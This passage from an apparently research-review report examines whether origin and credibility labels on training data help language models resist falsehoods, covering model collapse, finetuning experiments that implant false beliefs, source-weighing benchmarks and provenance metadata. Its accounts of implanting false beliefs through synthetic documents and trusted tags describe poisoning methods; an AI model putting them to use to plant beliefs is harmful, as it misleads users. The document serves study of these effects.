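Developers can also drop text whose origin label records AI involvement. The main technical argument for doing so is model collapse, which *Context Collapse* (2026) defines as a process in which models trained on their own output begin to "forget" the true distribution of the data. Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2024 by training successive models on the output of earlier ones and finding that the models deteriorated.

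Rare facts are lost first when models train on the output of earlier models. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence out of 1,000, and each new model learns only from 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. There is a 37 percent chance that the fact is missing from the first batch, in which case no later model can recover it.

The argument that models will collapse assumes that each generation of text replaces the one before, but old web pages mostly stay online. In a 2024 reply, *Is model collapse inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that collapse doesn't happen if developers keep the real data and add the synthetic data to it.

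A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a researcher estimates the average height in a country from a batch of real measurements, with an expected squared error of v. A computer then simulates a new batch of the same size around that estimate, the researcher estimates the average again, and so on. If each estimate uses only the newest batch, every round adds another v, and the error after k rounds is kv. If each estimate uses all the batches so far, batch k is only 1/k of the data, and the total error is

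v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

which never exceeds 1.65v. After ten rounds, the error is 10v if the researcher throws the old data away and 1.55v if she keeps them.

The second figure is still higher than the v she started with, so the simulated data didn't help. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) similarly finds, in a more general setting, that accumulating data prevents collapse but can't improve the model from one round to the next. It also points out that nobody has thoroughly evaluated the proposals to filter or curate synthetic data.

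A more pessimistic theory, "strong model collapse", concerns synthetic data with a consistent error. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its corpus grows. The proof describes a limit, so it is less alarming for anyone training on the current web than it sounds. For example, if one height measurement in 1,000 is 10 centimetres too high, the average will be 0.01 centimetres too high however many measurements there are. If people's heights typically vary by about 10 centimetres, this error exceeds ordinary sampling error only after about a million measurements.

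*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds the same kind of limit when a simple statistical model trains on a mix of real and synthetic data. Training on the two kinds in separate stages avoids it. A developer would need origin labels to separate them, so here the labels would be useful even if no data were excluded. The proof covers linear regression and may not carry over to language models.

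Experiments on language models give little support to a complete ban on AI-written text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that models trained only on synthetic text did worse than models trained on a mixture of synthetic and original web text, with every generation method tested. The mixture could also speed up learning, and rewriting noisy web pages turned them into useful training text. Allen-Zhu and Li likewise had a model write 40 versions of each biography in their dataset, which hardly affected how many facts a new model could store.

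In these cases the developer chose the generator and knew what it had written. AI-written text on the open web comes from unknown models given unknown instructions, and some of it is spam. *SynthSentry* (2026) observes that the known remedies for collapse assume that the developer controls the process, knows the generator or has labels. This is a good reason to record AI involvement and the model's name, but a weaker reason to drop every marked page, which would remove careful machine translations along with the spam.

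### Truthfulness

With web address labels, a model probably needs somewhat less training data, at least if it has a few billion parameters, and it is clearly easier to steer. Neither result shows that labels make a model more truthful. Most of the tests cover subjects such as school science and common sense, on which reputable and disreputable websites rarely disagree. A model could do better on these tests without becoming any less likely to repeat a false news story.

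TruthfulQA is the main exception. MeCo raised the score on it from 35.2 to 38.5 percent, but the unlabelled model trained on 50 percent more data and another trained on more carefully selected text both reached 37.8. The remaining 0.7-point difference is well within the sampling error, which is at least 1.5 points for a test of this size. Labels may therefore have helped here only by making the model somewhat better overall. TruthfulQA was one of the training datasets in the *DebugLM* experiments, so those results can't show whether tags reduce false answers.

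The country questions in *MAPLE* have conflicting answers, but each answer is correct in some country, so the model only needs to learn which answer goes with which country. If the training data contained a false report about the tap water, the model would have to prefer the accurate claim over the false one, even when the user's question had no label.

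## Experiments on whether labels change what a model believes

A model trained on a false report that a town's water is safe can make a shallow error by repeating the report, or a deeper one by telling a resident that they don't need a filter. Researchers need a way to measure what a model believes before they can test whether a label prevents the deeper error.

### Measuring belief

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) test whether a model believes a false claim it was trained on, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Their three measures include whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, and whether it maintains the claim when challenged. For the challenge, the researchers warn the model that its recent training included something false, or have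 a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

The remaining measure uses a probe, a small classifier that tells true statements from false ones by the activity they cause inside the model. The researchers train it on ordinary facts and then check how it classifies the implanted claim.

These measures can give different results, so using all three helps. When Slocum and colleagues merely told a model in its instructions that a false claim was true, the model used the claim in related tasks but often gave it up when challenged. "Belief" here means that a model consistently acts as if something were true, with some supporting evidence from its internal activity. These experiments don't settle whether a model has beliefs in the way people do.

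### Tags with a track record

The best evidence that a label can affect belief comes from finetuning experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. They used Pythia 2.8B, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with random aliases, so Cleopatra might become "xyz", and wrote six questions about each person, on topics such as occupation and century of birth.

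A definition connected an alias to a person and began with a tag, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags were random strings of six characters, so the model couldn't know in advance what they meant. Training then had two stages:

1. The model saw 1,000 definitions with a "reliable" tag and 1,000 with an "unreliable" tag, along with questions and answers about the aliases. After a reliable tag, the answers fitted the person in the definition. After an unreliable tag, they didn't. If the definition claimed that "abc" was Socrates, for example, the answers described someone else.
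2. The model saw only definitions, for new aliases and new people. Some had the reliable tag and some the unreliable one, with no questions or answers to show which were right.

Finally, the researchers asked the model questions about the new aliases, and it answered more of them correctly when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs, each with new tags and a new division of the people. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. The model had become equally good at predicting both kinds of definition. The tags affected only how far it believed the definitions, in the sense of using them afterwards.

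The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, partly because the test requires the model to have already learned about the people. It also grew as the tags became more accurate. When the tags were right 95 percent of the time, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more readily than correct ones with the unreliable tag, even though its training questions contradicted the wrong definitions. A credibility label that worked this way would make a model more likely to absorb a good newspaper's occasional errors.

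When the question was simply "What is the name of xyz?", however, the model did best on definitions with a third tag that it had never seen before the second stage. On that test, the first stage seems to have taught the model to discount the unreliable tag rather than to favour the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain the result, which reversed when they merged the two stages into one. On the same kind of question, the effect disappeared when the tag came after the definition, probably because the model had already predicted the name by the time it reached the tag.

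Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, ran a similar test on a much larger model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They invented 60 chatbots and had two made-up outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, describe each one differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained an unsourced description that agreed with one of the outlets. When these descriptions always agreed with TechNews, the model gave TechNews's version 98 percent of the time when asked about the other 20 chatbots. It did so 92 percent of the time when three quarters of the descriptions agreed with TechNews, and 60 percent when they agreed with the two outlets equally often.

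These effects are large, but the model only had to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues tested whether it would behave like the chatbot the better outlet had described, early results were inconclusive. By the standards of *Believe It or Not*, these results are evidence of shallow belief.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both experiments as inference, in which the model concludes that a source is reliable or unreliable because that best explains its training data. This may overstate the model's reasoning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a probe to detect which tag had accompanied an alias, and with their standard definitions it did no better than chance, so the model probably doesn't consult a stored record of the source when it answers.

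### False documents with good and bad sources

Slocum and colleagues got much more discouraging results with realistic text. They had language models write news articles, textbook passages and academic papers that assumed a false claim was true, then finetuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on them. A typical run used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each on a single claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The 24 claims ranged from plausible (the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022) to absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

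After training, the model used all but the most implausible false facts in related tasks and defended them in debate. Belief typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. In a separate test on a smaller model, a probe trained to detect implanted falsehoods missed the most plausible ones.

To test whether the sources' reputation mattered, the researchers had Claude revise the whole collection in several ways. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another attributed them to invented ones, and a third left them unattributed. All three produced about the same level of belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

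Explicit warnings did little better. One disclaimer, placed at the top of every document, said that the text was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer one also listed the false parts, and a third described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The disclaimers weakened the models' belief in the absurd facts but had little or no effect on their belief in the others. When the researchers asked the models whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the disclaimer and recognised the documents as false. A false report about a town's water is plausible, so it belongs with the facts that the models believed despite the disclaimers.

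In the standard version of the method, every false document began with the same meaningless marker, and the model learned to predict only the text after it. This made the model less likely to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations, but hardly reduced its belief in the claim when someone asked about the subject without the marker. The result bears on metadata conditioning because the marker did not confine the belief to marked text.

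An instruction to pretend was the only method that prevented belief in every kind of false fact tested, and it did so only in conversations. Each training conversation began by listing the false facts, stating that they were false and telling the model to play along. When the researchers removed the instruction, the model no longer showed the belief. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of documents, which limits its usefulness in pretraining, where nearly all of the text consists of documents.

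### Newer ways to make a label count

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found the same weakness in labels for fiction. After finetuning on documents that began and ended with notes stating that they were fictional, models identified the claims as fictional only about 9 percent of the time. When Penman replaced the notes with a separate module that edits the gradients (the adjustments that training makes to a model's weights), the share rose to about 91 percent, with no loss on two standard tests. Once trained for a given model and finetuning set-up, the module works on new documents without retraining.

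With this approach, the developer's software would read the label and decide which documents to send through the module, so the result would no longer depend on whether the model believes the label. However, this module teaches a model only that something is fiction. Credibility ratings come in degrees, and a low-rated site also publishes many true statements, which a model shouldn't learn to treat as invented.

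*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) instead proposes finetuning models on false claims, each labelled as false and paired with a fact-checker's correction. Unlike a bare disclaimer, a correction provides a replacement for the claim. But someone has to check every claim, and according to the paper, examples about health won't protect a model against political falsehoods. The method therefore can't replace a label that covers a whole source.

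Researchers can also train a model to trust a label. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted a model to accept any statement inside a "facts" tag, so that safety researchers could study how it behaves when it holds false beliefs. They finetuned the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts. Before each document, they put a tag containing the fact that the document assumed. They also included some documents with true facts, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood.

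Researchers tested each model by putting a new false fact in the tag and asking simple questions about it. The original model acted on the fact without naming the tag as its source in 9 percent of answers. Training on 100 facts raised this to 65 percent, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86 percent. Some of the increase must come from the model no longer mentioning the tag, because in a smaller test the original model went along with the tag in 30 percent of answers but did so silently in only 8 percent.

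Sutradhar and Roger also found some evidence inside the model. They used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and measured how often words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. When the model dealt with a false fact in the tag, these words came up much more in the original model than in the trained one. Under push-back, the trained model's belief was still weaker than that of a model finetuned on thousands of documents about that one fact. The new facts also came from the same generator as the training facts, and belief was lower on false facts from two public datasets.

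### Why the results differ

These studies may conflict because their labels got their meaning in different ways. The random tags had a track record, because each had correctly indicated whether 1,000 definitions would fit the answers. The disclaimers had only the meaning of their words, and nothing else in the finetuning data contradicted the false documents. Sutradhar and Roger's results fit this explanation, since the model's trust grew with the number of different facts for which the tag had been reliable. A side experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues also fits. They used "is" and "isn't" as the tags and skipped the first stage, so the tags had no track record. The model was better at naming the person behind an alias when the tag was "is", but no better at answering questions about that person's life.

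But well-known institutions also build up a track record during pretraining, and adding their names to false documents made no difference. Perhaps pretraining doesn't teach models to trust names in this way. The quantity of text may also have hidden the effect, because the comparison used the full collection of documents, by which point belief in many of the facts was already strong and a better source could add little. In the tag experiments, by contrast, the model saw only one short definition per alias, repeated over ten passes through the data. A fairer test of the institutions would use perhaps 2,000 documents, near the point where belief begins to form.

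Repetition in a prompt can also reverse a model's preference for more credible sources, as Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?*. Consistency seems to matter as well. Belief grew substantially when Slocum and colleagues revised their documents to agree more closely with one false account and to state it more directly. Making the documents look more realistic had much less effect. Krestnikov found something similar in further mathematical experiments on models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. When the model could learn the pattern that determined which wrong answer appeared, the share of probability on the correct solution fell from 5 points above the neutral level to 7 points below it. A label in the text would have to overcome both repetition and consistency to counter a coordinated campaign.

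It is also unclear how much of this applies to pretraining. The experiments on larger models all used finetuning, in which a single false fact can take up half of the data. Five million tokens would be less than a millionth of a pretraining corpus the size of Olmo 3's, and the corpus would probably also contain the true version of the fact. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did reproduce their effect in a tiny model trained from scratch, using aliases for whole numbers. The effect was weak but statistically clear, and the definitions had no effect when they gave the model more questions about each alias. If the same is true at a larger scale, labels would matter most for claims on which the corpus has little other evidence, such as a local story about tap water.

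### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have pretrained a large model with real credibility ratings and then tested it on claims about which reputable and disreputable sites disagree. The studies of web addresses in pretraining used real labels but mostly measured efficiency and general knowledge. The studies of what models believe used invented tags, disclaimers or fictitious outlets.

A good version of the experiment would train three models on the same corpus: one without labels, one with each site's real rating, and one with the ratings shuffled among the sites. The shuffled ratings are needed because scrambled web addresses helped models learn as much as real ones did. The test questions would carry no label, as in ordinary use, and would cover claims whose false version appears in the corpus at least as often as the true one. They should also include some claims that highly rated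 sites got wrong, to test whether the model's answers reflect the evidence or just repeat what those sites say. Since the effect of the random tags appeared at about 1 billion parameters, models of a few billion would be large enough for a first attempt.

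## Tests of how finished models weigh their sources

Until someone runs that experiment, tests of finished models are the best indication of how much a label could add. Language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, but some of that text discusses the press, so a model may already have learned that Reuters is more dependable than the *National Enquirer*. If models also applied what they had learned, credibility labels would be mostly redundant. The tests suggest that models have learned a fair amount about news outlets' reputations but use it unreliably.

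### Learn2Discern

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) describe the most direct test, a benchmark called Learn2Discern, in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They ask a model a question with a numerical answer, such as how many countries Africa has, and record its first answer, the prior. Then they tell the model that a named news site gave a particular number, ask "What do you think now?" and record the new answer, the posterior. The claimed number is the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. Africa has 54 countries, so the site might claim 18, 27, 54, 108 or 162.

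A model with good source discernment changes its answer more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. If P₁ is the prior, P₂ the posterior and R the site's reliability, the measure is

source discernment = ρ(|P₁ − P₂|, R)

where ρ is the rank correlation. Truth discernment replaces R with |P₁ − T| − |C − T|, where T is the true answer and C the claim. This quantity is positive when the claim is closer to the truth than the model's first answer was. Users seem to want both. In a survey of 144 American chatbot users, 96 percent agreed that a chatbot should change its answer more for more reliable sources.

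Ashkinaze and colleagues measured reliability with PC1, the composite of six sets of ratings. They chose 132 news sites, with 22 in each combination of high or low reliability and high, medium or low popularity, to separate the effects of reliability and popularity. The questions covered trivia, common-sense facts, American opinion polls and World Bank statistics. They ran nearly 670,000 trials across 13 models and five versions of the prompt.

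With the plain prompt, source discernment was between 0.02 and 0.06 for every model. Across all models, the size of the change had a correlation of 0.07 with a site's popularity and only 0.03 with its reliability. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models have learned to use popularity as a stand-in for trustworthiness. Newer and larger models were mostly better at truth discernment and at keeping a correct answer when a site contradicted it, but showed no consistent gain in source discernment:

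| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |

GPT-5 seems to have improved by judging claims instead of their sources, which works only if a model knows something about the subject. Models made better use of outside claims on question sets where their first answers were more accurate. A model has no reliable first answer about a local tap water story, so it would have to rely on the source.

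The correlations make the failure look somewhat worse than it is. They use the raw size of the change, so moving from 20 to 40 percent on a question about an opinion poll counts for more than moving from 2 to 4 on a question about legs, whatever the source. Even a model that weighed sources perfectly would score well below 1. Ashkinaze and colleagues also compared trials that had the same question and multiplier but different sites. The models moved further for the more reliable site 51 or 52 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. However, ties count as half, and the model kept its first answer in nearly half of all trials, which pulls the figure towards 50. The size of the failure is therefore uncertain, but these results provide little evidence that reliability mattered much.

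A cautious model might also discount the claim because it has only the user's word that the site made it. To check this, the researchers either told GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that they had searched the web and verified the site's statement, or presented the claim as a search result. Neither wording made a significant difference.

The newest of the 13 models, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, so the results may not hold for later models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which followed Shao and colleagues' instruction about counting sources almost exactly. But source discernment fell between GPT-4o and GPT-5, so there was no upward trend to extrapolate.

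### Judging a source and acting on the judgement

A model with low source discernment may not know which sites are reliable, or it may know but not use that knowledge. To find out which, Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted the model to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering and to change its answer more for a more reliable site. The ratings correlated with PC1 at 0.41, a little below the 0.50 that Yang and Menczer found between models and human experts. Source discernment rose to 0.09 with this prompt. It was 0.46 when measured against the model's own ratings instead of PC1.

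The models therefore judge reliability moderately well but only partly apply that judgement. The gap between 0.09 and 0.46 also roughly indicates how much an accurate label in the prompt could add, if models applied it as well as they apply their own ratings. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the models rated each site after seeing its claim. An absurd number could have lowered both the rating and the change in the answer, without the site's reputation having any effect. Another prompt that told the models to update their answers by Bayes' rule also raised source discernment, but the models then changed their answers too readily and gave up more correct ones.

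In *The SMeL Test* (SMeL stands for Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found a similar gap with whole documents. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters so that no model could already know about them. GPT-4o then wrote about each one in the style of *Encyclopedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan, a fan fiction site and an anonymous conspiracy theorist, and most documents carried a matching web address. In one example, an encyclopedia article gives an invented disability institute a budget of $11 billion, while a short story gives it $9.5 billion.

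The hardest task was to ignore a bad source when there was no good one. Each model was given one unreliable document among 15 irrelevant pages, with instructions to disregard untrustworthy sources and to answer "I don't know" if it lacked reliable information. Most models repeated the unreliable figure almost every time, and even the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed more than 35 percent of the time. They did much better when they had to choose between an unreliable document and a reliable one. All of them could also identify the better sources when asked, so they apparently recognised a bad source but had trouble leaving a question unanswered. Models that reason in writing before they answer did better on every task, although they sometimes warned against a source in their reasoning and then copied from it.

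The SMeL Test doesn't isolate the effect of a label, because the writing style changes along with the address. Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, each with one article from Reuters and one from a site with a poor reputation. They inserted a trivial detail that differed between the two, such as the colour of someone's shirt. The models generally did worse on these pairs, perhaps because both articles read like ordinary news. If models rely on style that much, a well-written false report would often fool them, and a label might help more than the results on invented documents suggest.

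### Preferences between sources

Schuster and colleagues found clear preferences that are consistent across models. They gave 13 openly available models two tables about an invented person, product or place. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to say which version was right. The researchers first measured the probability of each answer with no source named. They then attributed the tables to different invented sources, such as a government agency and a social media account, and measured how far the probability moved. Eleven of the models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. Government agencies ranked first overall. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, which fits the effect of popularity in Learn2Discern.

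These preferences are compatible with near-zero source discernment. In Schuster and colleagues' test, the two versions are equally plausible and the model has no prior information about the subject, so the source is the only basis for choosing between them. The sources also differ more in reliability. A civil registry is a far better authority on a date of birth than an anonymous account, but the gap in ratings between two news sites is a poor guide to which one correctly reports the number of pupils per teacher in Haiti in 1984.

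The order of preference no longer held when a table appeared twice. Repeating a social media account's table moved the models about 30 percentage points towards it, compared with 34 points when the second copy was attributed to a different account. When a single table named both accounts as its source, the shift was only 6 points. The models were in effect counting copies of the text. An origin label wouldn't have solved this, because each repeated table was already labelled as coming from the same account.

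Further training can apparently teach a model to handle sources more consistently, at least in an artificial setting. Schuster and colleagues finetuned Google's small model Gemma 3 4B to give the same answers with repeated tables as without them, and added an instruction to consider credibility. In conflicts between a government agency and social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33 to 7 points, even though neither type of source had appeared in the finetuning data.

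Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested how models respond to real outlets by swapping the outlet names on articles. They took stories about 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that shows left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same news, and asked 12 models to pick one of three articles about each event to show a reader. Most of the larger models favoured articles from left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers gave a right-leaning article the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, the models tended to choose it too. Telling them not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it. The results show that outlet labels affect which articles models choose, but not whether the labels affect what models believe or lead them to the truth.

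Some of the preferences were quite sensible. Models chose a paper attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time when it was about health, but only 19 percent when it was about computer vision. A single score for a whole website can't reflect this difference, so replacing a model's own judgement with such a score could make the model worse in specialised fields.

Khan and colleagues also replaced the names of sources with credentials alone, which is close to giving a model a numerical label. The models consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. With news outlets, some models favoured those with more followers and others favoured those with fewer. Stating an outlet's age could have a different effect from stating the year it was founded. A developer who put "Credibility: 80" in front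 of a page would therefore have to test how the label affected the model.

Models' stated preferences among sources were a poor guide to their choices in both studies. Schuster and colleagues compared the two for 195 combinations of model and source pairing. In 139, the model's stated preference was in the same direction as its behaviour but significantly stronger, and in 38 it was in the opposite direction. A developer who checks a model only by asking it to rate outlets could easily overestimate how well it uses them.

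### Where a model stores reputations

*Brand-as-Memory* traces the reputation of news outlets inside models that read images as well as text. The researchers made screenshots of the same articles under different mastheads and asked the models whether each was "a credible, trustworthy news source". In the main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probability of "yes", counting only "yes" and "no" answers, was about 99.8 percent for the *New York Times* and 1 percent for the *National Enquirer*. Logos without the outlet's name produced a similar ordering. The model made some errors, such as ranking the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, the reverse of Media Bias/Fact Check's order.

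A model processes its input in a series of layers. To find where the masthead takes effect, the researchers copied the internal activity caused by one masthead into a run with another, one layer at a time. In roughly the first 60 percent of the layers, this hardly changed the answer. Copying began to have an effect at layer 19, and by layer 21 it changed a "no" for the *National Enquirer* to a "yes". In a model from another family, the change happened at about the same relative depth. When the researchers adjusted the activity directly, the masthead's power to override the article's content fell by 41 percent.

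When an article under a reputable masthead showed signs of poor sourcing, the model still answered "yes". That override is less alarming because the question was about the source, and one badly sourced article does not make a good newspaper a bad one. The experiments are convincing evidence that models store reputations and use them when asked about an outlet, but much weaker evidence that models treat whatever a reputable outlet prints as true.

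### Chatbots with web search

The chatbots that people use can search the web, and they did much better in a test with real falsehoods. For its article *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American public broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to build a test from 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one and a leading one that assumed the story was true. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, while NPR collected results from four search engines.

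NPR counted an answer as a debunking if it corrected the falsehood at the start, accurately analysed the premise or the sourcing somewhere, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure, and anything in between was muddled. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the chatbots failed to challenge the falsehood in 12 of 180 answers, or 7 percent. Search engines failed on 18 of 120 result pages, or 15 percent. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries were mostly right, but most of Bing's failed.

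The chatbots' advantage over search engines depends on what counts as a failure. A page of links failed only if every relevant result repeated the falsehood. If muddled answers counted as failures, the chatbots' failure rate would be about a quarter. One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the total for search. The test used only 15 stories, so a few difficult ones could change the figures noticeably. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. NewsGuard, whose fact-checks served as the answer key, also sells AI companies data on falsehoods of this kind.

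ChatGPT did weigh the source in some answers. When asked how many people had signed a petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president, it noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in answers that succeeded, which suggests that bad sources sometimes caused the failures. Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine, so relying on a reputable name made the answer worse.

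Other tests of chatbots seem more worrying. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a report in which the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, found state-aligned propaganda in 57 percent of responses. That figure appears to count the sources that chatbots cite, and an answer that rebuts a false story may cite the outlet that published it. NPR found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) covers a NewsGuard audit in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 percent of the time. That result is harder to discount, and it shows how much results depend on which chatbots and falsehoods a test includes.

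### From prompts to training

Much of the contrast between NPR's results and Learn2Discern's probably comes from what the models could read and how they could reply. In Learn2Discern, a model sees one number from one site and, with the plain prompt, can reply only with a number. A chatbot with search can read several reports and explain why a story is doubtful. It may also find an existing fact-check. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93 percent of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76 percent of unchecked ones. NewsGuard had fact-checked every story in NPR's test, so these may have been relatively easy cases. The chatbots could have succeeded by finding a correction, without discounting the original source. A false report about one town's water supply is much less likely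 to have a published correction.

None of these tests measures what a label would do in training. In most of them, the researchers put the source next to the claim, and the chatbots in NPR's test could look sources up. A claim that a model learned in training usually has no source attached when a user asks about it, so the model has no source to weigh. A model could weigh sources perfectly in these tests and still repeat a falsehood from its training data. A developer could also reduce the influence of unreliable pages on what a model learns without making it better at weighing the sources in a prompt.

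Indirect evidence suggests that the mix of sources in training data affects a model's answers. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models answered the same questions about China's government and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. The difference probably reflects the text available in each language, since much of the Chinese text comes from government-controlled media. Wack and other researchers also found signs that fact-checks improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. If the mix of sources has this much influence, a developer may get more from using labels to filter or weight the training text than from showing them to a model that often fails to act on what it knows about a source.

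## How much of the web is labelled and whether labels survive collection

A developer can filter or weight text by label only if the label is still attached when the developer receives the text. The best measurements are of signed origin labels on news photographs. Each month, IPTC runs a crawler that checks the main picture in up to 20 recent articles per publisher for metadata embedded in the file. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that in July 2026 only 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22 percent, had such a label, in the form of a C2PA manifest.

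Four runs between 19 May and 1 July found 4, 5, 15 and 15 such images. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) reports that by 1 November they made up 0.54 percent of 7,350 images from 477 publishers, or about 40 images. The share more than doubled in four months, but that could be because a few publishers changed their software.

OpenAI had signed six of the 15 manifests in July, IPTC four (all on its own website), Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker, newspaper or broadcaster had signed any. The six from OpenAI presumably mark AI-generated pictures, so a developer who assumed that any image with a credential was a real photograph would often have been wrong. Thirteen of the 15 manifests passed validation. Of the other two, one failed because the image had changed after signing, which usually happens when a delivery network compresses the file again, and the other because its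 certificate had expired. Neither failure suggests forgery, so a filter that rejected every invalid credential would probably discard some genuine ones.

Ordinary unsigned metadata is only slightly more common. In November, 9.9 percent of the images had at least one of the fields that IPTC defines, and 377 of the 477 publishers had none on any image. IPTC's *Per-field breakdown* reports that in July, 7.1 percent of images had the creator's name and 6.8 percent had the date. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) compares its results with a 2018 study by the company IMATAG, which found that 80 percent of images had no embedded metadata. By September 2026, the share was 89.3 percent. IPTC samples only lead pictures, which are the most likely to keep an agency's credit, so the decline in metadata is probably real.

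The share of images that a publisher credits can change a lot. *USA Today* went from crediting none of its sampled images in 2019 to crediting 95 percent, while the *Washington Post* went from 31 percent to none. IPTC usually can't tell whether missing metadata was removed or never added, so its figures combine how often metadata is added with how often it survives.

No comparable count seems to exist for text. A crawler could in principle count signed articles, but counting watermarked ones would require every AI company's detector.

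### Losses on the way into a corpus

In October 2025, Washington Post reporters posted a video from OpenAI's Sora, with its Content Credential intact, to eight large platforms (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*). All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip was synthetic, and they had to open the description to see this.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested whether platforms label AI-generated posts. Its first audit, in October 2025, found that five platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105. Some failures came from mismatched formats. Meta's image generator records AI involvement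 in an older IPTC field, and IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube failed to recognise some of the generator's images that Instagram recognised.

A platform may read a label without showing it. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data and sometimes use it only internally. Google and Meta both own platforms and train models, so they may be able to collect credentials at upload that outside crawlers don't receive. A nonprofit such as Ai2 has no such access. California's ban on knowingly stripping provenance data, which starts in January 2027, could reduce this advantage.

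Image datasets lose more. LAION-5B, a well-known one, consists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Developers normally shrink pictures to a standard size for training, which means writing new files, and a manifest in the old file doesn't carry over unless the software deliberately saves it. Software can still use a fingerprint of the picture to look up a stored copy of the manifest, but Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse (2025), in *Content ARCs*, warn that an international standard for fingerprints uses only 64 bits. Among n pictures with random fingerprints, the expected number of pairs that match by accident is about

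n² / 2⁶⁵

If fingerprints were random and had to match exactly, the expected number of false pairs among 5 billion pictures would be 0.7, which is harmless. But resizing a picture changes a few bits of its fingerprint, so the software has to accept near-matches. If it tolerates up to six differing bits, each fingerprint matches about 83 million possible values instead of one, and the expected number of false pairs rises to about 56 million. Real fingerprints aren't random, and pictures that look alike push the number higher. A developer could accept that error rate when looking for AI-generated images in bulk, but not when deciding which photographer made a particular picture.

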